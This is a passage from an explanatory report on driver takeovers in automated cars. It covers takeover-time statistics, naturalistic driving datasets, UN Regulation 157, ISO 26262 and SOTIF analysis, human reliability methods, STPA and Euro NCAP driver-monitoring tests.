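A driver who takes about the average time to take over has enough time with either time budget. With the shorter one, a driver who takes 7 seconds hits the obstacle at full speed.

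Even hard braking takes 56 metres, so a driver with a 7-second time budget has to be on the brake within about 5.1 seconds. Suppose takeover times with one warning design have a median of 3 seconds, a mean of 3.4 and a long tail of slow drivers (a log-normal distribution with a log standard deviation of 0.5). About 14 percent of drivers would miss the deadline. With a second design, the mean is slower, at 3.7 seconds, but the times vary much less (a log standard deviation of 0.2). Only 4 percent of drivers would miss the deadline, so comparing only the means would lead to the wrong choice of design.

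Takeover times have a lopsided distribution, and Zhang and colleagues found that groups with longer averages also varied more. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that some people in the pooled studies could have been far slower than the group averages, and that collisions are among the outliers. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) likewise advises designers to consider the range of times as well as the average.

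Estimating how often drivers take over too late requires many more participants than most studies have. Even if all 26 participants in an experiment take over in time, the true share of late drivers could be as high as 11 percent.

Extending the budget to 10 seconds moves the deadline in the example to about 8.1 seconds and cuts the first design's late share to 2 percent. But Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, and individual studies recommend budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. They would rather have the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. In the studies they tabulate, the average buffer works out at 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time.

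### Takeovers on real roads

Two datasets from 2026 record takeovers in everyday driving. Both cover Level 2 systems, so the drivers usually took over without being asked, and there is no request from which to time their response. Both teams recorded with equipment from comma.ai, whose openpilot software can steer many ordinary cars. Much of the data came from volunteers in the openpilot community, who are probably more interested in the technology than most drivers.

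Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips from 364 drivers in 99 car models. Factory-fitted systems were driving in about two-thirds of the clips. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and after the automation switched off, with road video and speed, pedal and steering data. After removing turns, lane changes and stops at lights, they studied 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle.

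In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and this order is partly due to how the systems work, since pressing the brake often switches them off.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the 5 seconds after the switch-off than in the 5 seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and around a quarter were still unresolved after 5 seconds.

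This doesn't mean that drivers made things worse, because the time to collision can fall at first even when a driver brakes hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. Braking at 1.25 m/s² relative to the car ahead is just enough to avoid a crash, but the time to collision keeps falling until the relative braking exceeds 2.5 m/s². A driver who brakes at a relative 2 m/s² will therefore be safe, even though the time to collision drops at first. The data can't show what the automation would have done if left on, but they do show that measuring only until the driver first touches the pedal misses the lowest time to collision in many takeovers.

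Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded transitions in both directions in *BATON* and added a camera facing the driver. The full dataset has 204.9 hours of driving by 173 people in 108 car models. A fixed subset for testing prediction software contains 1,800 occasions when a driver switched the automation on and 1,793 when control returned to the driver. Drivers started 92.5 percent of the returns.

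In one test, software received 5 seconds of data and predicted whether the driver would take over within the next 3. Predictions were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing earns roughly the share of clips that precede a takeover. With pedal and steering data, the best model scored 0.514, against 0.120 for guessing. Without those signals, and with the recording cut off at least a second before the driver acted, the best score was 0.070, against 0.035 for guessing. Even with the pedal and steering data, the best model caught only 28 percent of takeovers at one false alarm per hour.

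The software was therefore mostly recognising takeovers that had already begun. The cameras and vehicle data showed little of what made the drivers decide to act. That is discouraging for cars meant to tailor their takeover requests to the driver, although BATON tests whether a takeover is coming, while a Level 3 car would need to predict how long one will take. The data are also uneven, with five people supplying 31 percent of the hours in the subset and one type of assistance set-up accounting for 96 percent of the transitions.

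Neither dataset contains the occasions on which a driver should have taken over and didn't, so neither gives the miss probability $m$.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

To get a Level 3 motorway system approved in Europe and many other countries, carmakers have to meet *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which UNECE, a United Nations commission, wrote for automated lane keeping systems. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), added provisions for lane changes.

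The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand. When the end of the permitted stretch of road is known in advance, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. If something unexpected happens, such as a fault or the loss of lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It keeps driving in the meantime and must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. Displays that the person was using for something else go blank, which UNECE says is meant to prevent misunderstanding or misuse.

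If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand, though it may start at once after a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It also has to brake or swerve by itself when a crash is imminent, so the driver is not responsible for avoiding a sudden collision.

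With 10 seconds' warning and gentle braking, a car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 200 metres between the demand and standstill. At 130 km/h it covers more than 520 metres, which is probably beyond the reliable range of its sensors, so at high speed it needs a good map to identify an upcoming planned stop.

The car must also check throughout that the driver is able to respond. It must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat or unbuckles the seat belt. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the car gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

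These checks can detect a sleeping driver but can't predict whether an awake one will respond quickly, and Eriksson and Stanton's newspaper readers would have passed them. Before the car hands over control solely because the driver has taken hold of the wheel, it must confirm from the direction of their eyes or head that they are attending to the road. This guards against a driver grabbing the wheel without looking, but the Volvo drivers who were looking at the obstacle when they hit it would have passed this check too. The regulation sets a minimum time for the driver to respond but doesn't specify what share of drivers must respond within it.

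### When nobody responds

The automatic stop changes the arithmetic of the joint system, because a driver who misses the request no longer causes a failure unless the stop goes wrong too. If the stop itself fails with probability $h$, the earlier formula for a car that warns the driver of a share $d$ of its failures becomes

$$m = d\,m_{\text{warned}}\,h + (1-d)\,m_{\text{silent}}$$

We can assume that 2.3 percent of drivers respond too late, as in the 10-second example, and that a stop fails 1 time in 20. We can also assume that nobody catches a silent failure, since a Level 3 driver is allowed to look away.

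| Share of problems the car detects | Missed without the stop | Missed with the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| 99.9% | 2.4% | 0.21% |

In the first row, the stop helps only a little because nearly all the remaining misses are problems that the car never detected. In the second, it cuts the misses elevenfold. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any car whose driver may look away. The stop makes the system much less dependent on the driver responding in time, but it does nothing when the car fails to detect a problem. A tester who measures only takeover times therefore leaves out the most important quantity, the share of problems that the car detects.

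The stop can also cause harm. A car that halts in its own lane on a motorway at night is the kind of obstacle that both BlueCruise cars hit. Its hazard lights help, and a car that can change lanes may reach the hard shoulder if the road has one. A driver who wakes up halfway through the stop and takes control of a slowing car in fast traffic is in a harder position than one who responded to the first chime. The risks from the stopped car and the late takeover both belong in $h$, but there has been too little Level 3 driving so far to measure it.

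### Which Level 3 cars can people buy?

There may soon be even less, because Mercedes and BMW, the only makers offering Level 3 in Germany, are giving up their systems, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW had charged €6,000 for its version. By April, S&P Global (2026) was describing regular deactivation, and therefore frequent handovers, as one reason why such systems had disappointed customers. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable. Stellantis had shelved its own system in 2025.

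Neither maker had returned to Level 3 by November, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, so no new Level 3 car appears to be on general sale in Germany or the United States in late 2026. People who bought one earlier may still be using it. In China, Level 3 is limited to road tests and pilot fleets like Arcfox's. BYD has just obtained a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

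*Mercedes-Benz unveils hands-free driving* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that Mercedes's Level 2 alternative, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is also coming to Germany. Buyers who would have had at least ten seconds to look up from a newspaper in slow traffic will instead get a car that drives itself in many more places. But they won't be allowed to read in it, because UN Regulation 171 (EUR-Lex), which covers such systems, requires the driver to keep driving at all times.

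## How do safety engineers put the driver into the analysis?

UN Regulation 171 requires the driver to keep driving, but the car's engineers still have to decide how far to rely on that, years before they have a finished car to test with ordinary people. Until then, they use analysis methods that start from a description of the car and an assumption about the driver, and produce either a probability or a list of design requirements.

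### Controllability in ISO 26262

The car industry's usual method of accounting for the driver dates from the 1990s, when electronics already controlled functions such as ignition and fuel injection. According to *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020), the UK government set up MISRA, a consortium, to write guidelines for the new systems. MISRA rated the danger of an electronic fault partly by its controllability, meaning whether the people at risk could react correctly and in time to avoid harm. ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, uses the same idea.

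The engineer begins with a fault, such as a lane-centring motor that suddenly pulls the wheel towards the next lane, and places it in a driving situation. The engineer then rates how severe the injuries would be (S0 to S3), how often cars are in that situation (E0 to E4) and how controllable the event is (C0 to C3). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A, the least strict, to D. If the risk is low enough, ordinary quality management is sufficient.

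The level sets how rigorously the company must develop and test the part. For random hardware failures, the target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at level D and less than one in 10 million hours at level C.

For the motor fault at motorway speed, severity and exposure are both at their highest, so the driver's rating settles the matter.

| Class | Drivers expected to avoid harm | Level the motor needs |
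|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Quality management only |
| C1 | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | 90 to 99% | C |
| C3 | Under 90% | D |

This approximates the joint failure rate in coarse steps. The more of a part's faults drivers can correct, the more often the standard allows it to fail.

Monkhouse and colleagues object that the method assumes the driver is always aware of the situation, and Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, make the same point about the four classes. That assumption is a fair starting point for a car driven by hand. With hands-free lane centring, the driver may not have touched the wheel for an hour when the motor fails. An engineer who pictures someone steering by hand might rate the fault C2 and build the motor to level C, when the same fault with a hands-free driver is probably C3 and requires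 level D. The method lets the engineer assume a hands-free driver, but the arithmetic won't reveal the omission if they don't.

A Level 4 car has no driver to rate, so Shinde and colleagues propose rating the car's own fallback by how reliably it reaches a safe stop before a fault becomes dangerous. Three of them work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Each rating would apply only under stated conditions, because a car designed to stop on the hard shoulder can't do so where the shoulder is blocked. The proposal is not part of the standard.

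### Twenty drivers out of twenty

Engineers can rate controllability by judgement or test it on people. The usual test, from a European code of practice for driver assistance, exposes each of 20 drivers to the fault or system limit. If all 20 cope, the company may claim that at least 85 percent of drivers would.

The reasoning is a single multiplication. If only 85 percent of all drivers could cope, the chance that 20 drivers picked at random would all do so is

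$$0.85^{20} \approx 0.039$$

If only 85 percent of drivers could pass a test, the chance that 19 randomly chosen drivers would all pass is about 4.6 percent. This is below the customary 5 percent, so if all 19 pass, a company can rule out a pass rate of 85 percent or lower with 95 percent confidence. Researchers at BMW found in *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021) that this number of drivers is enough. To show with the same confidence that the pass rate is above $c$, a company needs at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln c$ trials with no failures.

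| Share of drivers who can cope | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | 19 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The last row is for a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000, the figure for the alert driver in the earlier joint-failure example. Each trial needs a new driver, and at half an hour each, as on the Volvo track, 2,995 trials would take about 1,500 hours of driving. A single miss would raise the number of drivers needed to about 4,740.

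The guidance in ISO 26262 accepts 20 clean results as evidence for C2, although C2 means that at least 90 percent of drivers can avoid harm, and showing that would take 29. It notes that a test for C1 may not be feasible. The BMW researchers likewise recommend expert assessment for the higher levels. A code of practice from EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research association, allows companies to sign off controllability on the basis of tests with customers, expert assessments, or both. But an expert who knows where the system fails can't be surprised by the failure. The most favourable rating a fault can get from a driver's reaction therefore tends to rest on the weakest evidence, and for the lane-centring motor that rating determines whether the fault is level B or level D.

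Good designs also often fail the test. If 95 percent of drivers can handle a system, the chance that all 20 test drivers do is only 36 percent. The BMW researchers calculate that a company can tolerate one failure among 30 drivers, or two among 40, and still claim that 85 percent of drivers can handle the system. They suggest testing 59 drivers and allowing four failures. A system that 95 percent of drivers can handle would pass that version about 83 percent of the time. The company has to set the number of drivers beforehand. If it adds ten drivers whenever one fails, or retests after each failure, a poor design will eventually pass.

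In Wiggerich's track test, the car ahead swerved to reveal a crash target. All 19 people driving by hand avoided it, just enough under the rule to claim that at least 85 percent of drivers would. Of the 20 using Autopilot, 17 avoided it, which supports a claim of only about 66 percent. A controllability rating based on the manual drivers would have been wrong for those using Autopilot, even though the hazard was the same.

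Volunteers on a test track are also sober and awake. EUCAR's checklist includes whether a driver with impaired capability, such as an elderly or suddenly ill person, could also control a failure, but a sample of 20 will contain few or no such people.

### Hazards without a fault

The BlueCruise cars did not brake for stopped vehicles because they were not designed to do so reliably at that speed. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while hazards of this kind fall under its companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), ISO 21448.

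*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard's basic terms, functional insufficiency and triggering condition. A functional insufficiency is a design weakness that may lie dormant until a triggering condition brings it out. In San Antonio, the insufficiency was the cruise control's rule of ignoring stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, and the trigger was a car stopped on a fast road. Engineers list the dangerous scenarios they know of and reduce the risk by changing the design or restricting where the system works. They then test widely to find scenarios they hadn't thought of.

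Safety engineers account for the driver by analysing foreseeable misuse. Direct misuse can trigger dangerous behaviour, as when someone switches on a motorway system in a city where it doesn't detect pedestrians. Indirect misuse, such as not paying attention, makes a hazard harder to control. The San Antonio driver's glances at the navigation screen would be indirect misuse, so an analysis under ISO 21448 should have considered them. Considering misuse improves on a method that assumes an attentive driver.

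Van der Ploeg and colleagues separate misuse from abuse, which they define as use by a driver who is incapable of driving when needed. The standard excludes abuse on the grounds that nobody can predict it or collect accurate statistics on it. The analysis would therefore cover the Philadelphia driver's phone use but not her drinking. That reason isn't very convincing for alcohol, because police and hospitals have measured drivers' blood alcohol for decades. The exclusion may still make sense as a way to divide responsibility between carmaker and driver, but any estimate of the joint failure rate has to include drunk drivers.

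#### A test of the takeover request

Van der Ploeg and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO looked for causes of mode confusion, which occurs when the driver is wrong about what the car is doing. They wrote their report for the Dutch transport ministry, which was considering whether to include human factors in the approval of new cars. They read the manual of a BMW with both Level 2 and Level 3 modes and drew a diagram of every signal that passes between car and driver when the mode changes. For each signal they asked whether the receiver might miss it, notice it without taking it in, or misread it. Then they drove the car in Germany to see which of these happened.

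In one drive, the Level 3 mode had been on for a few seconds when the slow traffic ahead sped up and the car signaled the driver to take over. He saw the gap opening and pressed the accelerator to the floor. The pedal had no effect because he was only touching the steering wheel lightly, and in that mode the pedals work only when the driver is holding the wheel.

The car was complying with UN Regulation 157, which allows the accelerator to end automated driving only if the driver is holding the wheel. The rule guards against accidental presses, so dropping it would replace one risk with another. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could respond with a spoken reminder to grip the wheel. Testing the car's parts would not have led to this cheap improvement.

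On another drive, the display showed that the automated mode was "ending soon" but gave no countdown, and the takeover request came suddenly. The driver happened to be watching the road. The team also found that one mode change didn't work as they had understood it from the manual.

This exercise produces a list of weaknesses in the design, but it doesn't estimate how often any of them would cause a crash. The team tested a small set of mode changes, and the accelerator problem appeared only because traffic happened to move off at the wrong moment. They leave open how an analyst could find all such cases.

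#### Counting misuse in a simulator

Patel and Jung (2025), in *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse*, tried to quantify one misuse scenario. In their simulator, the lane markings disappeared during a lane change and the car prompted the driver to take over. The driver kept the car in its lane in 22 of 50 runs. That 44 percent success rate would put the scenario well within class C3.

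Patel and Jung counted a takeover as late if it took more than 1.77 seconds. They cite Eriksson and Stanton for this limit, but the fastest takeover in that experiment took 1.9 seconds. In Patel and Jung's own examples, meeting the limit also didn't determine whether the driver stayed in the lane. One driver took over after 2.77 seconds and stayed in the lane, while another took over after 1.16 seconds, turned the wheel much further, and left the lane. The results are also counts of runs, which are weaker evidence about the population than results from the same number of separate drivers would be.

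Analysts applying ISO 21448 use the severity and controllability ratings from ISO 26262 to judge whether a scenario is dangerous enough to need action. Monkhouse and colleagues note that this leaves analysts doing thought experiments about likely hazards, which become harder when the driver and the car share the driving. An analyst who has listed driver inattention as misuse can still forget to account for it when rating controllability.

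### Error probabilities borrowed from power plants

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of driver error without testing drivers. The analyst splits a task into steps, assigns each step a probability of error, and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure. Engineers developed the approach largely for nuclear power plants. One of the simpler versions is SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

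SPAR-H separates diagnosis (working out what is happening) from action (carrying out the response). The basic error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst rates eight conditions, including available time, stress, experience and interface quality, and multiplies the basic probability by a published factor for each.

We can apply it to the Volvo track test, where the driver had 3 seconds to realise that the car wasn't going to stop, and then brake or steer.

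| Step | Basic probability | Time | Stress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realise the car won't stop | 0.01 | Barely adequate, × 10 | Normal, × 1 | 0.10 |
| Brake or steer | 0.001 | Just enough, × 10 | High, × 2 | 0.02 |

The driver succeeds only by getting both steps right, so the probability of failure is

$$1 - 0.90 \times 0.98 \approx 0.12$$

A second analyst might point out that the car gives no sign of having missed the obstacle, and rate the interface as poor (× 10). The owner bought the car two months ago, so the analyst also rates experience as low (× 10). The three factors for the diagnosis step now multiply to 1,000, and 0.01 times 1,000 is 10, which is not a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable conditions. If $p_0$ is the basic probability and $F$ the product of the factors, then

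$$p = \frac{p_0 F}{p_0 (F - 1) + 1}$$

which gives 0.91 for the diagnosis step, and about 0.91 for the whole task too.

On the track, 28 percent of drivers hit the object, while the two analysts, following the same rules, estimated 12 and 91 percent. The correction can also lower the estimated probability of failure when conditions get worse. With a poor interface, little time and normal experience, only two conditions are unfavourable, so the correction doesn't apply and the diagnosis step fails with probability 1. If the driver is also inexperienced, the correction applies and the probability falls to 0.91.

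Comparisons may be more reliable than the absolute figures. If the obstacle appeared early enough for the first analyst to rate the available time as normal in both steps, the probability of failure would fall from 12 percent to 1.2 percent, a much larger drop than removing the stress would produce. An engineer could reasonably conclude that earlier detection would reduce failures more than a calmer warning sound, even without trusting either percentage.

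#### Do the numbers hold for drivers?

SPAR-H's figures are for trained operators who have written procedures, colleagues in the control room, and usually minutes to think. An ordinary driver has none of these. But drivers have far more practice at braking than operators have at any emergency procedure, so 0.001 for the action step may not be far off. The 0.01 for diagnosis looks much too low. In the dashcam experiment, people missed 18 percent of hazards even when half the clips contained one, though they saw each clip only briefly.

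The more serious gap is that none of the eight conditions covers trust in the automation. Almost all the Volvo drivers who crashed had expected the car to respond. An analyst can treat this expectation as the result of a poor interface or lack of experience, but the size of the adjustment then comes from a factor meant for something else. Analysts could replace the factors with values measured on drivers, but that would require the experiments the method is supposed to avoid.

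The method also follows one person through a sequence of steps, whereas in a supervised car the driver and the automation work at the same time. Researchers at UCLA's Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences and Norwegian colleagues developed concurrent task analysis to address this problem, originally for autonomous ships. The analyst lists the person's and the machine's tasks side by side and marks every point where one depends on the other. In a Level 2 car, the driver's decision whether to brake depends on knowing whether the car is tracking the vehicle ahead. If the car doesn't display that, a multiplier for the driver's stress doesn't account for the missing information. The analysis identifies the dependency, but the analyst still has to get a probability from another source.

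Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023) report in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* that the role of operators and users is frequently overlooked in the design of autonomous systems.

### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does not use probabilities. Nancy Leveson at MIT developed it from the view that accidents in complex systems come from inadequate control, which can occur even when every part works. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, diagrams what each controller controls and what feedback it gets, and asks how each control action could be unsafe. An action may be missing when needed, harmful when given, badly timed, or stopped too soon. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons a controller would act that way, such as a wrong mental model of what the system is doing.

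In this example, a car centres itself in its lane and holds its speed. If the camera loses the lane markings, the car stops steering, an icon changes from green to grey, and the cruise control stays on. When the markings return, the driver must press a button to restart the automatic steering. The hazard is that the car leaves its lane, and the control action in the table is the driver's steering.

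| How the action is unsafe | What happens | What the driver wrongly believes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The road bends and the driver doesn't steer | The car is still steering |
| Harmful | The driver pulls back while the car correctly follows a temporary lane | The car has misread the markings |
| Too late | The driver steers after the car has crossed the line | The car is about to correct itself |
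| Stopped too soon | The driver lets go when the markings return | The steering restarts by itself |

Nothing has broken in any of these rows. The first belief is easy to hold because the car still controls its speed and feels much as it did before. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe an on-road study of a Tesla Model S in which participants believed the car was steering when it was only holding its speed or doing neither. They often found out from a researcher or from something unexpected the car did, rather than from the display.

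Each row suggests a requirement. The car could sound a chime when it stops steering, and slow down if the driver doesn't respond. It could show the temporary lane it is following. It could restart the steering by itself, or make it obvious that it hasn't. The main attraction of the method is that engineers can write these requirements into a specification before anyone has built the car.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has tried it alongside older techniques. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) tabulates unsafe control actions for a generic lane-centring system and traces each one to a hazard. NHTSA derived five safety goals for the vehicle as a whole from all the techniques together.

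STPA does not help analysts choose between conflicting requirements. On a road with worn paint, the chime might sound every few minutes until drivers ignored it or switched lane centring off. To decide whether the chime is worth having, analysts need to estimate how often the markings vanish and how many drivers would notice the grey icon without it. The list also depends on what the analysts think to ask, so they can never be sure it is complete. Monkhouse and colleagues add that the control diagrams get complicated, and propose a simpler model of the driver and car as a basis for the analysis. They tried it on three assistance features and concluded that it still needs an accompanying method before analysts can use it.

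### Searching for unsafe states

A formal model lets a computer search through such cases automatically. In the lane-centring example, only three facts describe the state: whether the car is steering, whether the driver believes it is, and whether the road is bending. Of the eight possible combinations, the dangerous one is a bend where the car isn't steering but the driver thinks it is.

The checker starts with the car steering, the driver aware of it, and a straight road. The markings vanish but the driver still believes the car is steering, then the road bends, and the checker has reached the dangerous state in two steps. If the engineer adds a chime and a rule that the driver's belief always changes when it sounds, the checker finds no route to that state. If the rule allows the driver to miss the chime even once, the checker finds the route again. The engineer has to supply the rule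 about the driver, and the proof of safety holds only if that rule is correct.

Shaikh and Krishnan got more surprising results from their model of a convoy under adaptive cruise control, in which the cruise control lengthened the gap to the vehicle ahead as the driver tired. The checker found that slowing down to lengthen the gap made the journey longer and the driver more tired, so the gap had to grow again. Each adjustment was sensible, but after a few rounds together they pushed the driver's fatigue past the acceptable limit. The model satisfied both safety conditions when Shaikh and Krishnan fixed the length of the route and kept the cruise control on throughout, but when they let the driver override it, the checker found cases in which the driver sped up and got too close.

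Each search took less than five seconds on a slow computer, so an engineer could repeat it after every design change. The search outputs a sequence of events that leads to danger, and the natural remedy is to add a requirement, such as having the car urge the driver to rest before the gap reaches a certain length.

Errors in the driver model are harder to catch, because a checker searches a faulty model as thoroughly as a correct one. For example, Shaikh and Krishnan's code, as printed, gives the driver the "fast" reaction time for every type of control, because the listing omits the commands that end each case. Their results do differ by type of control, so the version they ran was presumably correct.

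A model of this kind could also give a joint failure rate if its steps had probabilities. Van der Ploeg and colleagues cite work by Janssen and others that represents uncertainty about which mode the car is in and what the driver believes. To calculate the joint failure rate, someone would have to measure how often drivers miss the chime.

### Numbers or requirements

The controllability test and human reliability analysis are the methods that estimate how likely a driver is to fail. The test uses real drivers, but its estimate is coarse. Even if all 20 drivers in a test pass, the true failure rate could still be nearly 15 percent. SPAR-H, a form of human reliability analysis, can produce an estimate as small as 1 in 1,000 in an afternoon without testing any drivers.

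ISO 21448, STPA and formal models mostly produce design requirements. So does ISO 26262, which turns its rating of the driver into a requirement for a component. Many requirements can be justified without numbers. For example, a car that has stopped steering should make that clear to its driver, whatever share of drivers would have noticed anyway.

Engineers need a numerical miss rate when a requirement has a drawback, as a frequent chime does, or when a company has to show that its car and driver together crash less often than the driver would alone. They need the rate for owners who have used the system for months, which none of these methods can provide before the car is on sale.

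## What do safety ratings and regulations test?

Rating organisations and regulators are better placed than a carmaker's engineers to find out how experienced owners behave, because they deal with finished cars and can keep collecting evidence after the cars go on sale. Most of their tests instead measure how the car drives or how its driver monitoring reacts when somebody looks away from the road.

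The table shows what the main schemes cover. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research body funded by American insurers, and Consumer Reports is a non-profit that tests products.

| Scheme | How the car drives | How the car monitors the driver | How ordinary drivers behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP star rating | Yes | Yes | No |
| Euro NCAP assisted driving grade | Yes | Yes | No |
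| IIHS safeguard rating | In part | Yes | No |
| Consumer Reports rating | In part | Yes | No |
| UN Regulation 171 | Yes | Yes | Through carmakers' reports after approval |
| US federal rules | Emergency braking, from 2029 | No | Through crash reports |

### Euro NCAP's scripted driver

In January 2023, Euro NCAP began testing the cameras that watch the driver, according to *Euro NCAP's Current and Future In-Cabin Monitoring Systems Assessment* by Palao, Fredriksson and Lenné. Carmakers and their suppliers helped develop the test, and Lenné worked for Seeing Machines, which sells such systems.

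Euro NCAP's current *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) offers 15 points for dealing with distraction and 10 for dealing with drivers who are impaired, asleep or unresponsive. To earn the distraction points, the car must detect a single look away lasting 3 to 4 seconds, shorter looks that add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and phone use. It must then warn the driver immediately with a visual signal and a sound or vibration.

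Warnings earn only 5.5 of the 15 points. The other 9.5 are for making the car more cautious, mainly by having its collision warning or emergency braking act at least 0.2 seconds sooner when the driver is distracted. At 80 km/h, a car travels about 4.4 metres in that time. A car that does both may stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one.

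Carmakers supply most of the evidence in a dossier, which a laboratory then spot-checks. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) describes the checks. A test driver wears a randomly chosen cap, hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses and drives in a straight line at 20 to 80 km/h. After watching the road for 4 seconds, the driver looks at a set point, such as the central screen, until the car issues a warning or 5 seconds have passed. In some runs the driver turns their head (an "owl" movement), and in others they move almost only their eyes (a "lizard" movement). For a single long look, the warning must come within 0.2 seconds of the time the carmaker declared.

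The test driver may use ordinary cruise control to hold the speed, but normally may not use adaptive cruise control or lane centring. So the laboratory usually checks these distraction warnings with the driving automation switched off.

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) asks carmakers how often their system recognises each behaviour. It gives indicative figures of 80 percent for most long looks away from the road, 60 percent for short looks and phone use, and 40 percent for a sleeping driver. These are not pass marks, and the distraction figures come from short recordings of people acting out the behaviour. The guidance also suggests no more than about one false alert in 20 hours, which carmakers measure using recordings of unscripted driving. But reviewers check only the moments when the system raised an alert, so they don't count the distractions it missed, although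 the same recordings would contain them.

False alerts matter because drivers will switch off a system that annoys them. According to Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026), a system that can't tell whether a driver is looking at something related to driving or at something unrelated nearby will have to use the same 3-second limit for both, and will issue more alerts. Euro NCAP also has its test drivers note false alerts on public roads, and it can withhold points from a system that drivers would find hard to accept.

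### Would the 10-second rule have caught the San Antonio driver?

The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact. That is well over Euro NCAP's threshold of 10 seconds in 30, so a system that added up the driver's glances would probably have issued an alert. It isn't possible to tell when, because the record before the last 5 seconds contains only Ford's two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each issued after the driver had looked away for 5 or 8 seconds.

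The estimate includes the entire look that led to the first alert, though only one second of it fell within the 30-second window. The looks that certainly fell within the window total 10 to 13 seconds, so he was closer to the limit than the NTSB's figures suggest.

Whether the count ever reached 10 also depends on how long he looked up in between. If he never looked at the road long enough to restart the count, the alert would have come between 14 and 8 seconds before the crash, at best a few seconds before Ford's own second alert. If he did look long enough after that second alert, only the 4 seconds of his final glances would have counted, and the system would not have alerted him. He had up to 3 seconds to look up before the recording starts.

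Under Euro NCAP's rule on short glances, the count ends when the driver has looked at the road for long enough to interpret the situation fully. The carmaker declares how long that is, and the test driver keeps each glance at the road shorter than the declared time. The NTSB gives this reset as a 2-second look at the road, but that figure is not in the rule, either in the current version or in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2025), the edition the NTSB cites. Two seconds does appear elsewhere, as the minimum time the car must stay more cautious after the distraction ends. Ford's 0.2-second reset would be hard to defend as long enough to interpret the situation fully, but another carmaker could choose 1 second and still earn the points.

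We can be more certain about the rule on single long looks. The look that triggered Ford's second alert lasted at least 5 seconds, so a system that warned after 3 or 4 seconds would have alerted the driver at least a second earlier, when the Honda was already in view or about to be. But he looked at the screen again after Ford's alert, and he might have done the same after an earlier one.

The phone test would not necessarily have detected the Philadelphia driver's behavior either. To earn all the phone points, a system must detect a phone held on the upper left or upper right of the steering wheel, just below the windscreen, and one held up in front of the windscreen to either side. The test does not include the central area straight ahead of the driver. Whether the dark object at the top of the wheel was in a tested position depends on exactly where she held it.

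### Grading the assistance

Euro NCAP grades supervised automation separately from its star rating, under its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). It gives up to 100 points for how well the car drives, 100 for how well it keeps the driver engaged and 100 for its back-up systems. The total is the lower of the first two scores plus the third. A car that gets 90 for driving, 60 for engagement and 70 for back-up therefore totals 130, a "moderate" grade. If Euro NCAP counted the driving score instead, the total would be 160, which is "very good". Improving this car's steering would not raise its total unless the car also kept the driver more engaged.

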